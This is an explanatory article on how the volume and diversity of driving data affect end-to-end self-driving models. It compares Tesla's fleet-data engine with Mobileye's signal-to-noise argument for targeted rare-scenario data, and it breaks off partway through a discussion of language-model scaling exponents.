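# Driving data volume and data diversity in training autonomous vehicles

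## How driving data trains a car, and what volume and diversity mean

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Engineers traditionally split that software into separate modules that find the objects around the car, predict how they will move and plan a path among them. Many developers have since moved to end-to-end models, which are single neural networks that take in camera images and output the path the car should follow. Engineers improve such a network largely by changing the driving recordings they train it on, and companies disagree about which recordings produce better driving. Volume is the amount of driving in a training set, and diversity is the range of places, conditions, manoeuvres and rare situations that driving covers.

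### Learning from a recorded driver

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what a recorded driver did in each situation. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces its use in driving to ALVINN, a neural network from 1988. Most end-to-end systems still learn mainly this way, according to *nuReasoning* (2026), which presents a dataset of difficult driving situations.

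In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings from cars whose cameras took ten images a second. For each moment in a recording, the network receives the camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command, such as a turn coming up in so many metres. It needs the command because the driver's intended direction can't be told from a picture of a junction. The network then outputs a path for the next three seconds, made up of 15 points a fifth of a second apart. The correct answer, or label, is the path the driver actually took over those three seconds. Training measures the gap between the two paths, adjusts the network's internal weights to shrink it, and repeats this for a large number of moments. Nobody has to mark the correct path by hand, so potentially every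 recorded hour can be used for training. A stretch of recorded driving used this way is called a demonstration.

The usual measure of the gap is displacement error, the distance in metres between where the model would have put the car and where the driver put it. Suppose a driver holds a straight lane at 12 metres per second (about 27 miles per hour), while the model's path falls slightly behind and drifts to the left:

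| Time ahead | Driver's position | Model's prediction | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 m ahead | 12 m ahead, 0.4 m left | 0.4 m |
| 2 seconds | 24 m ahead | 23.4 m ahead, 0.8 m left | 1.0 m |
| 3 seconds | 36 m ahead | 34.5 m ahead, 2.0 m left | 2.5 m |

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of the last column, 1.3 metres. The final displacement error (FDE) is the last entry, 2.5 metres. Naumann and colleagues also count a prediction as a "miss" if its end point is more than 2 metres off, as this one is.

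Displacement error measures how far a model's path is from the one the driver took, even though there are often several good paths. If a driver steered left around a box in the road, a model that would have braked safely behind it gets a large error. To address this, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of rare situations from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, includes human grades from 0 to 10 for three candidate paths in each situation. A model gets the grade of the best path it comes close to, with a deduction for its distance from that path.

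### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Displacement error is measured in an open-loop test. The model predicts a path from a recorded image, and the testing program compares it with the path the human driver took. The next recorded image is the same whatever the model predicted. Even if the predicted path would have put the car on the kerb, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane, where the driver kept the car. Such tests take few resources and can be run on any recording.

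In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves a real or simulated car and changes what the cameras see next, so errors can build on one another. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, the cameras show a view that is rare in recordings of careful drivers. The model then has few examples to copy, and its next prediction is likely to be worse. Researchers call this distribution shift. Houston, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce it in *One Thousand and One Hours*, a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, by adding artificial disturbances to the training examples, so that the model also practised from positions the recorded car had never been in.

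Closed-loop scores vary a lot in what they measure. Houston and colleagues let the model steer one car through a replay of recorded traffic. The other cars could not react to it and might hit it from behind, so such crashes were not counted. Naumann and colleagues used two highway scenarios in a simulator and measured how far the car went before it left the drivable area. This is a reasonable test of lane-keeping but does not cover traffic lights. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and academic partners, rebuilt real scenes in 3D so that the camera view changed with the car's position. Their total score weights safety and efficiency at 25% each, rule-keeping at 20%, and comfort and navigation at 15% each.

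### The form of a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. For data, a common form is:

error = floor + B / D^c

D is the amount of training data. The floor is the error that, according to the fit, would remain however much data the developer added. B is the error above the floor when D equals one unit, and the exponent c sets how fast the error above the floor shrinks as D grows.

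As an invented example, if the floor is 0.5 metres, B is 2, c is 0.5 and D is in hours, then 16 hours of driving give an error of 1.0 metre, 64 hours give 0.75, 256 hours give 0.625 and 1,024 hours give about 0.56. Each fourfold increase in driving halves the gap between the error and the floor, so the same improvement takes more and more driving. If the floor is zero, the formula becomes a plain power law and the error keeps falling towards zero. Naumann and colleagues compared four candidate formulas and found that the version with a floor suited their overall results best.

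The formula's floor is specific to one model, one test and one kind of data, and a larger network may have a lower floor. D measures only the amount of data, not what the driving contains. Naumann and colleagues deliberately kept the proportions of road types, daylight and road surface close to constant as their training sets grew, so their curve describes adding more of the same mix of driving. The formula does not cover what happens when a developer adds unusual driving.

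### Volume and its units

Developers count volume in miles or kilometres, in hours, in clips, and in demonstrations. These do not convert neatly. nuScenes, a much-used public dataset that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) assembled in Boston and Singapore, makes a useful comparison with three larger collections:

| Dataset | Counted in | Hours | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
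| nuScenes (Caesar and colleagues) | 1,000 clips of 20 seconds | 15 before cutting, 5.5 after | 242 km before cutting | 16 km/h |
| Lyft (Houston and colleagues) | 170,000 clips of 25 seconds | 1,118 | 26,344 km | about 24 km/h |
| NVIDIA internal (Naumann and colleagues) | hours | over 8,000 | over 400,000 km | about 50 km/h |
| Li Auto (Zheng and colleagues) | 4 million demonstrations | about 30,000 | – | – |

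A thousand hours of driving covers about 16,000 kilometres at the average speed of the nuScenes cars and about 50,000 at that of NVIDIA's cars. Measuring data by distance rather than hours therefore favours companies with many motorway miles over those whose cars drive slowly through city centres.

Clips are a worse unit because researchers choose their length. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) cut recordings of 30 seconds to 50 minutes into 10-second clips and counted each clip as one sample. Five-second clips would have doubled the number of samples without adding any driving. Zheng and colleagues' demonstrations average about 27 seconds each. Reported hours can also disagree. Xu and colleagues describe the WOD-E2E dataset as about 12 hours, but its 4,021 segments of 20 seconds total 22.3 hours, the figure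 Huang and colleagues list.

Not all the driving a fleet does becomes training data. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the carmaker Rivian's plan to learn from its customers' cars, whose recorders upload only "important, interesting events". Customers may drive millions of miles while a small fraction reaches the training set, so the fleet's mileage is an upper limit on the volume of real driving it supplies.

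### The senses of diversity

Diversity is harder to count, partly because the word covers several things that need not go together.

The most obvious kind of diversity is place. NVIDIA offers researchers a dataset of 1,727 hours from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities, where road signs, lane markings and local driving habits differ. Data can also vary in weather, light and road type. In the internal NVIDIA set that Naumann and colleagues used, 84% of the driving took place in daylight, 9% at night and 7% at twilight. The road was dry for 70% of the driving, wet for 25%, and covered in snow or ice for 5%. Urban roads made up 52%, motorways 36%, residential streets 8% and rural roads 4%. Diversity also includes the range of manoeuvres, such as whether the car only follows its lane or also merges, turns and changes lanes. It also includes rare events, such as an animal in the road or a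 police officer directing traffic by hand.

Developers can set targets for these kinds of diversity when they select data. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, a 2025 NVIDIA paper, describes choosing 3.1 million 20-second clips from a larger store to match target shares for region, traffic density, speed, manoeuvre, road type, weather, light, and unusual structures such as tunnels and tollbooths.

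A dataset can be diverse in one way and narrow in another. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) contains 36,204 hours of dashcam video from 10,538 towns and cities in 238 countries and territories, but it deliberately excludes crashes and other incidents to focus on ordinary driving.

A million miles of driving on a single commuter route has ten times the volume of a hundred thousand miles across many cities. If the route is 20 miles long, the million miles consist of 50,000 trips past the same junctions, and after the early trips the rest add almost no new places or road types. Every trip still brings different traffic, and the set may cover a wide range of weather and light if the trips run all year and at all hours. The many-city set has far more kinds of junction, sign and street, but it could have less varied weather than the commuter set if its drivers went out only on dry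 afternoons.

The Lyft dataset is a real example of data from a single route. Twenty cars drove a 6.8-mile stretch of Palo Alto, California, between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. from October to March, covering it the equivalent of about 2,400 times. Houston and colleagues chose one route because they expected the first driverless services to run on a few busy routes, where it is easier to specify what the car must be able to handle. When they trained a model to forecast the movements of other road users, its average error fell from 1.08 metres with 1% of the training data to 0.77 metres with all of it. But the test drives came from the same route, so the gain is weak evidence of how the model would perform on other roads.

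### How lopsided ordinary driving is

Most recorded driving is uneventful. Lane keeping accounted for 91.8% of the NVIDIA data, turns for 5.2% and lane changes for 3%. If those shares hold for driving time, the 8,192-hour training set contains about 7,500 hours of lane keeping and fewer than 250 hours of lane changes.

Careful selection does not remove the imbalance. Caesar and colleagues chose the 1,000 nuScenes clips by hand for being interesting, but straight driving and regular turns still make up about 90% of the manoeuvres, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026). *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) reports that nearly 70% of the headings in the training portion are within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of straight ahead.

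An average error taken over such data can barely change even when a model becomes much better or much worse at a rare, dangerous manoeuvre. If lane changes make up 3% of the test, for example, cutting the error on them from 1.6 metres to 0.8 lowers the overall average by only 2.4 centimetres.

Some objects appear even less often. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent eight months searching every image in 11 existing driving datasets for 90 rare kinds of object and scene. *SearchAD* defines rarity by how seldom a thing appears in driving data, so a dog counts as rare even though dogs are common. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images (under 0.08%), and some appear in fewer than 50.

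Among the 11 datasets, having more images does not guarantee covering more classes. nuScenes contributes 80,314 images and contains 56 of the 90 classes, while WildDash2 contributes 5,068 images and contains 80. This is partly because the nuScenes images come from only 1,000 short clips, sampled twice per second, so dozens of them show the same street with the same objects.

Xu and colleagues measured rarity by distance, running automatic rules over 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs to find construction zones, debris, aggressive cut-ins and other difficult situations. The rules flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those. This gives the 0.03% threshold of WOD-E2E, or about one mile in 3,100. The figure covers all the categories of rare situation together, so any single category is rarer, and it also depends on what the rules could detect. If the same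 rate held everywhere, the million commuter miles would contain about 300 such miles and the hundred thousand city miles about 30, but the 300 would include only situations that can occur on that one route.

A clip can show a rare object without showing rare driving. Huang and colleagues include a clip in their dataset only if the unusual element made the car respond, such as by braking, yielding or changing lanes. Embacher and colleagues would count a horse in a field beside the road as rare, but Huang and colleagues would exclude the clip if the car didn't react to it.

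Developers draw different conclusions from this imbalance. Some argue for volume, because rare situations turn up in proportion to the miles driven, so the company that records the most driving will end up with the best driving system. Others argue that another mile of ordinary driving teaches a model very little, so developers should seek out varied places and rare scenarios even if the training set stays smaller. Still others argue for simulated and driverless experience, because copying people can improve a model only up to a point, and a model learns more from the consequences of its own driving, in a simulator or in a car with nobody at the wheel.

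## The case for volume: large fleets meet rare events

The case for volume starts with the long tail, the many kinds of driving situation that are each very rare but together cause much of the danger. A company with cars on enough roads will eventually record events that nobody could arrange for a thousand drivers to encounter, such as a loose horse on a motorway.

Tesla, the American electric carmaker, is the best-known advocate of volume. It had delivered more than 10 million cars by October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). It also had 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, software that drives the car while the owner watches and can take over. The recordings these customers' cars send back are called fleet data.

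### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a fleet encounters a loose horse on average once per 10 million miles. If the encounters are independent, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−n / 10 million). That is 37% after 10 million miles and 5% after 30 million, so a fleet needs about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one encounter.

A network learns little from a single recording. To collect 1,000 recordings, showing horses by day and night, near and far, standing and running, the fleet has to drive about 10 billion miles. Luck matters much less at this scale, where the count will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of cases.

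Only a very large fleet can drive that far. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, imagined 100 test cars running around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, which comes to about 22 million miles a year. Tesla's customers drive about 13.7 billion miles a year with FSD switched on, a figure that Jin (2026), in *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают*, takes from the Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt. The difference is more than 600-fold:

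| Event happens once per | Miles for a 95% chance of one | Miles for about 1,000 | Time to 1,000, 100 test cars | Time to 1,000, Tesla customers using FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 1 billion | 46 years | 27 days |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 10 billion | 460 years | 9 months |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 100 billion | 4,600 years | 7 years |

This calculation assumes that the miles are spread over the places where the event can happen. Suppose all the loose horses are in a region with 1% of the country's driving, so they turn up once per 100,000 miles there. A company that drives only 0.1% of its miles in that region will meet a horse once per 100 million miles, and will need 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one. A company that never drives there will never see one, however many miles it drives elsewhere.

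Tesla's miles are unevenly spread across regions. 苏 reports that by October 2026 FSD was available in nine EU countries, where customers had driven a little over 160 million kilometres (100 million miles) with it. That is less than 1% of what customers worldwide now drive with FSD in a year. An event that happens only on European roads, once per 10 million miles, would appear about ten times in those miles. Tesla can also collect recordings from cars that people drive by hand, so it has better coverage of Europe than the FSD miles alone provide.

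### General methods and more data

Supporters of volume also expect a simple method with a lot of data to beat a clever method with less. The computer scientist Rich Sutton called this the "bitter lesson" of AI research: general methods that improve with scale eventually overtake methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. According to *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), much of the autonomous driving field implicitly applies this lesson by avoiding hand-designed connections between modules, training one network end to end, and then continuing to add data and computing power. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who work at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, disagree with this approach.

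Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, gave investors a more concrete argument, recorded in the transcript *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*. A neural network has to learn from examples which parts of an image matter. If engineers train it to find lanes using random pictures from the fleet, most will show a straight highway, and the network may then predict that the lane on a curving residential street goes straight on. Engineers can't simply tell it that the painted lines matter and the trees and buildings don't. They can only add labelled pictures of curves until it learns the pattern, and then do the same for wet roads at night, shadows, forks, tunnels and construction sites. Karpathy said that experiments at Google, Facebook, Baidu and DeepMind all showed accuracy rising with more data, although later studies of driving models have measured how quickly that gain shrinks.

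Karpathy wanted a large amount of varied, real data, and said that Tesla could get it from its fleet. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that he repeated the point at a research workshop that year, saying that success is "guaranteed" for a large network trained on "large, clean, diverse" data. On this view, a company gets diverse data by running a large fleet.

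Karpathy asked for real data because engineers can only simulate situations they have thought of. Tesla used its simulator heavily in 2019, including for training, but the fleet had sent back a picture of a truck carrying a truck carrying another truck, which Karpathy said he hadn't known existed. He added that simulating a busy construction site means predicting how people, animals and cars respond to each other, which is close to solving self-driving itself.

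Tesla's choice of sensors fits the same argument. Many competitors use lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and detailed maps made in advance. Karpathy argued in 2021 that nobody could collect and maintain such maps for the whole world. Tesla's cars work out the layout of the road from eight cameras as they drive, so in principle the same network can drive anywhere, and recordings from anywhere can help train it.

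### How a customer's car supplies training data

Tesla calls its method of collecting data the data engine. Karpathy described it in the 2019 and 2021 talks, and *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, gives more technical detail. A patent describes what a company might do, so its numbers are examples and may not match Tesla's actual settings.

The cycle begins when engineers train a network on labelled recordings. Tesla then sends the network to customers' cars, where it runs in shadow mode, making predictions from live camera images without controlling the car. The car compares these predictions with the older software's output, the driver's actions and, on cars that have it, radar data. If the new network predicts that the lane goes straight but the driver steers left, the network has probably made a mistake that engineers would like to see.

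A trigger is a rule that makes the car save a recording of such a moment. Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers by 2021, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. Some are general and fire when two cameras give conflicting readings of an object, when camera and radar readings conflict, or when the driver takes over from the software. Others fire on a chosen scene, such as a tunnel entrance or a car with something on its roof.

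The patent explains how a car can recognise a chosen scene without much extra computing. Suppose the network often misreads the road at tunnel exits:

1. Engineers gather a small set of pictures with and without tunnel exits, perhaps a hundred or a thousand.
2. They run the pictures through the network that is already in the cars and take the numbers that one of its later layers produces.
3. They train a small program, called a trigger classifier, to turn those numbers into a score for how likely it is that the picture shows a tunnel exit.
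4. Tesla sends the classifier to the cars. Each car computes that layer's numbers anyway as it drives, so the classifier adds little work.

Tesla's patent describes cars starting to gather pictures of a new kind of scene within minutes, without an update to their driving software.

The car saves a clip only if the score passes a threshold. Engineers can add other conditions, such as the car's location or whether the driver has recently switched off an automated feature. In one example, the car collects a clip at most once every 30 minutes. It then uploads the clip over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, with details such as the time of day, speed, braking and steering angle.

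Tesla then has to label the clips. In 2021 it did this with networks too large to run in a car, combined with radar readings and human checks. These networks use the whole clip, including what happened after each moment, so they can estimate an object's distance and speed better than software that has to react in real time.

Some clips need no human labelling. To train a network to predict cut-ins, where a car from the next lane moves in front, Tesla requested clips of them from its fleet. Because each clip showed when the car cut in, the earlier frames could be labelled automatically with the time remaining, such as 1.3 seconds. Tesla collected about half a million images in this way. A driver's steering likewise labels the path for imitation learning, and Karpathy credited this kind of data with teaching Tesla's cars to drive cloverleaf junctions.

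Finally, engineers add the clips to the training set, retrain the network, test it on its earlier mistakes and run it in shadow mode again. The dataset Karpathy presented in 2021 had gone through seven such rounds. Tesla let the cut-in network control cars only after the team was satisfied with its rates of false alarms and misses.

Cut-ins are common, so a large fleet can quickly collect half a million images of them. Collecting half a million examples of an event that happens once per 10 million miles would take 5 trillion miles of driving, and by Kalra and Paddock's figure, Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. Even the largest fleet can collect only a modest number of examples of the rarest events, so the case for volume depends on networks being able to learn those events from hundreds or thousands of examples.

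### Miles driven and miles trained on

As in Rivian's plan, data from most of the Tesla fleet's driving never leaves the cars. Tesla told investors in 2019 that every mile driven by a car with its newer hardware was training the network. At most, this is true in the sense that the software can check every mile for something worth saving. The dataset that Karpathy presented in 2021 contained one million 10-second videos, or about 2,800 hours. NVIDIA, whose chips Tesla used for training, put the fleet at more than 1 million cars at the time, so the dataset averaged less than 10 seconds per car.

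Tesla's training set was about a third as long as the 8,192-hour set that Naumann and colleagues used at NVIDIA. The two sets are not interchangeable, because Tesla chose its clips for difficulty and used them to train a network to detect objects rather than copy a driver's path. But the comparison shows that a company with a million cars can have a smaller training set than a company with a small test fleet.

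Tesla's training data has probably grown a great deal since then. In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, said that customers had driven 12 billion miles with FSD and that Tesla had trained on more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving, from which it had extracted unusual cases. The source is *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a blog post by BASENOR, a company that sells Tesla accessories. At 600,000 miles per lifetime (12,000 a year for 50 years), 1,000 lifetimes would be 600 million miles, or 5% of the 12 billion. This is a rough estimate, since Elluswamy didn't define a lifetime or say how much of that driving the extracted cases made up.

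### Tesla's figures for the miles needed

Tesla's *Master Plan, Part Deux*, which chief executive Elon Musk published in 2016, estimates that "worldwide regulatory approval" would need about 6 billion miles. Tesla's cars were then gathering just over 3 million miles a day, so reaching that total would have taken about five and a half years. The plan expects approval to come well after the software has become much better than an average human driver, so the 6 billion miles are for convincing regulators.

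In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", because reality has "a super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes the post. Musk was replying to Paul Beisel, who had written about the gap between demonstrations and finished products, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*. Musk did not explain how he got the number. It equals the mileage needed to collect 1,000 examples of an event that occurs once per 10 million miles, but this may be a coincidence.

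Supervised miles, which software drives while a person watches and can take over, passed 10 billion in May 2026. Carscoops noted at the time that an unsupervised version for customers still seemed a long way off. The electric-car news site Electrek doubted that reaching any particular mileage would make cars autonomous, because some data is more useful than other data.

Passing 10 billion supervised miles may not have tested Musk's claim. BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Approaching 9 Billion Miles* (2026) cites a Tesla commentator who argued that Musk meant manually driven miles that Tesla had used for training. This reading fits the words "training data" better, since Tesla trains on only part of what its customers drive. But it makes the claim hard to check, because Tesla's published running total counts miles driven with FSD.

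That total grew from nearly 6 billion miles at the end of September 2025 to 12 billion in July 2026. If customers kept up the pace of 13.7 billion miles a year, the total would have reached about 17 billion by early December.

### Miles to prove that a car is safe

A developer also needs miles to show that a finished system is safe, and these are harder to get. Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than American drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their formula is:

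n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take a fleet of 100 test cars 12.5 years.

The arithmetic for how far a developer must drive to be 95% sure of meeting a loose horse also applies to proving safety. Here the developer wants to drive far enough that a car as dangerous as a human driver would, with 95% probability, have killed someone. If nobody has died by then, the car is probably safer than a human driver.

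The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume no deaths. If the cars sometimes kill people, the developer has to estimate how often. Kalra and Paddock calculated that, for a fleet about as safe as human drivers, estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. The 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet is no worse than people on that measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't "drive their way to safety" on deaths before releasing a product, and also need other methods.

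Supervised miles can't simply be counted towards the 275 million, because when a driver takes over before a collision, the record reflects how safe the software and the driver are together. Proving that a car is safe on its own takes driverless miles, with no one in the car responsible for driving. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had covered about 10 million autonomous miles by December 2026, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo's.

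Miles used to prove safety also have to come from the same software. A 2021 clip of a loose horse can still help train a network in 2026, but the safe record of Tesla's 2021 network is little evidence that its replacement is safe. The developer also has to count ordinary miles in their usual proportions to prove safety, whereas it can discard most of them for training. A huge fleet therefore helps much more directly with training a network than with proving that it is safe.

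### Objections to data from customers' cars

Some Tesla customers drive badly, and a network that copies them may learn to follow too closely or roll through stop signs. Karpathy said in 2019 that Tesla might choose to imitate only the better drivers, and that it had many technical ways of selecting them. A large fleet makes this possible, but discarding the other drivers' clips increases the amount of driving needed. If Tesla kept clips from only the best tenth of its drivers, it would need ten times the driving to collect the same number of rare events, so 1,000 loose horses would take 100 billion miles instead of 10 billion.

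This objection is weaker for some uses of the data. A picture of a horse helps a network recognise horses no matter who was driving, and the cut-in labels come from what the other car did. The objection matters most for imitation learning, and it still applies when Tesla selects its drivers carefully, because even a good driver records only one of several reasonable paths.

Customers' cars also carry fewer sensors than test cars. A Tesla's recordings have no lidar measurements of distance, and in 2021 the company began removing radar from new cars too. Karpathy argued that people judge depth and speed by sight and that Tesla's networks had learned to do the same. Customers' cars also have an advantage, because a network trained on their recordings will run on cars with similar cameras.

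A company that wants lidar in its final product can combine both kinds of data. Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, trained its planning software on recordings from both fully equipped test cars and cheap camera pods on the roofs of ordinary passenger cars, according to its paper *Powering Data-Driven Autonomy at Scale with Camera Data*. Tesla also supplements customer data with a separate set of vehicles that gather camera and sensor data for training and validation, according to its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*.

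Bandwidth limits how much data any fleet can send back. Tesla's 2021 dataset took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes for each 10-second clip. At that rate, an hour of driving would produce 540 gigabytes, far more than most owners' internet connections could upload every day. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, one day of the fleet's current supervised driving would produce about 450 times as much data as the 2021 dataset. Stronger compression would reduce the volume a lot, but Tesla would still have to leave most of the data in the cars.

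Privacy law can also limit the data a fleet provides. Karpathy said that Tesla anonymises all the data it trains on, but some countries restrict where the data can go. China does not allow Tesla to take driving data out of the country. When Tesla launched FSD there in 2025, its only training material from China was videos it had found online, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's plan for the next 5 years*. Tesla had many cars in China by then, so a large fleet in a country doesn't guarantee usable data from it.

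The most direct objection to the arithmetic is that a car has to recognise a rare event to record it. Asked in 2021 whether Tesla could automate the writing of triggers, Karpathy said this would be very hard, because a person has to realise that tunnels, for example, are a problem. General triggers, such as a driver taking over, will catch some of the events nobody thought of, but will miss those the driver handled calmly with the software switched off. If triggers catch half of the loose horses, the fleet needs 60 million miles instead of 30 million for a 95% chance of recording one.

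Mobileye has a very large fleet but doesn't hold the volume view. Its driver-assistance systems are in cars from many manufacturers, and its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports that more than 8 million vehicles upload data every day. Mobileye describes more data as "necessary, but not sufficient", because most of it shows ordinary driving and each addition helps less with the rare cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua include searching a large fleet's recordings for rare events among the methods that help, but they would start from a mistake that the current network makes repeatedly, such as missing pedestrians whose legs are hidden, and search the recordings for more examples of it. If there are too few examples, Mobileye generates artificial ones.

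## The case for diversity: why common miles teach little about rare events

The loose-horse calculation assumed that 1,000 recordings are enough, however rare the horse is. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) disputes this, arguing that a network trained on an ordinary mix of driving needs more recordings of a rarer event, and that each recording takes more miles to find. If this is right, the driving needed grows much faster as events get rarer than the volume case allows, and a developer gains more by changing what the training set contains than by enlarging it.

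### Signal and noise

The argument starts from two features of driving data. Difficult situations are rare, and a recording shows only one of several good responses.

If half of drivers who catch up with a slower lorry on an empty motorway overtake it and half stay behind, the best a network can do is give each choice a probability of 50%. But training compares that prediction with one recording at a time. When the recorded driver overtook, training adjusts the weights to make overtaking slightly more likely, and when the driver stayed behind, it adjusts them back. The adjustments cancel on average but not exactly, as 10,000 coin tosses rarely give exactly 5,000 heads. The typical gap between heads and tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses, and is about 100 after 10,000. So these recordings keep moving the weights around at random, even after the network has learned everything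 it can from them.

The same weights also have to store what the network knows about loose horses. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two quantities after T training steps, each of which uses one example:

1. The signal comes from the rare scenario. If it has probability p, it appears about pT times. In their model it has one correct response, so every appearance moves the weights the same way and the total movement is proportional to pT.
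2. The noise comes from the ambiguous common examples. Each one pushes the weights in a more or less random direction in a space of d dimensions, where d is how many numbers describe one input. Only about 1/√d of each push falls along the direction that matters for the horse. Over T steps the pushes add up like coin tosses, to about √(T/d).

Dividing the signal by the noise gives p√(Td). The network learns the scenario reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires:

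T > 1 / (d × p²)

Because p is squared, a scenario that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many examples. With an invented d of 1,000, the formula gives:

| Scenario's share of the training set | Examples needed in total | Examples of the scenario among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 billion | 10,000 |

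The volume arithmetic held the last column at 1,000, so an event ten times rarer needed only ten times the driving.

A developer can't change how often horses get loose, but can change p, the scenario's share of the training set. Raising the share of a one-in-10-million scenario to one in a million cuts the total examples needed from 100 billion to 1 billion, and the examples of the scenario itself from 10,000 to 1,000. In this model, targeted data, which a developer adds because it shows a chosen scenario, therefore helps far more than the same amount of random driving. There is a limit, since the shares have to add up to 100%. A thousand scenarios at 0.1% each would leave no room for ordinary driving.

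### From one scenario to the whole tail

To generalize from one rare scenario to all of them, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that scenarios follow a Zipf distribution. When the rare scenarios are ranked from most to least common, the probability of scenario i is proportional to i^(−β). With β = 2, the tenth scenario is 100 times rarer than the first, but with β = 1.25 it is only about 18 times rarer. The smaller β gives a heavier tail, in which probability falls slowly and scenarios far down the list still matter.

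Now suppose the network has learned every scenario down to rank i and none below it. Its error, ε, is the total probability of the scenarios it hasn't learned. The rest is algebra, leaving out constants:

1. The total probability below rank i is ε ≈ i^(1−β).
2. Reaching an error of ε therefore means learning down to rank i ≈ ε^(−1/(β−1)), where a single scenario has probability p ≈ ε^(β/(β−1)).
3. Putting that p into the formula for one scenario gives T > 1 / (d × ε^(2β/(β−1))).
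4. Solving for the error gives ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

With β = 2, reaching an error of 1% means learning the 100 most common scenarios, the rarest of which has a probability of about one in 10,000. Reaching 0.1% means learning the 1,000 most common, the rarest of which has a probability of about one in a million. Because that scenario is 100 times rarer, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 100 times as much data.

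The last step is a scaling law with a floor of zero and an exponent of (β−1)/(2β). The exponent depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of the tail left after learning the 10 commonest scenarios | Share left after the 1,000 commonest | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.06% | 0.25 | 16 times as much |
| 1.5 | 24% | 2.4% | 0.17 | 64 times as much |
| 1.25 | 48% | 15% | 0.10 | 1,024 times as much |

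Mobileye made the same distinction, without the mathematics, in earlier slides for investors. In the optimistic case, handling a few rare events removes a large part of the remaining risk. In the pessimistic case, there are so many kinds of rare event that handling any one of them barely reduces the risk.

Nobody knows which case describes driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a β of 1.25 as an example of a heavy tail, but they do not measure β on real roads. They point out in their companion post that this value gives an exponent of 0.1, close to what they say researchers observe in large networks.

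### The exponent

The claim about large networks comes from research on language models. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" to say that error falls with an exponent below 0.1, but exponents that small come from an earlier study. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws with no floor on the error and found exponents of about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size. The Chinchilla study, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, used a formula with a floor and found exponents of about 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size.

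Most of the gap between the two comes from the floor, which is 1.69 in the Chinchilla fit, in units of training loss (the number that training tries to reduce). For a very large model, going from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens (pieces of words) lowers the loss from about 2.34 to 1.87. That is a fall of only 20% for a hundred times the data, an apparent exponent of about 0.05. But the part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.65 to 0.18, an exponent of 0.28.

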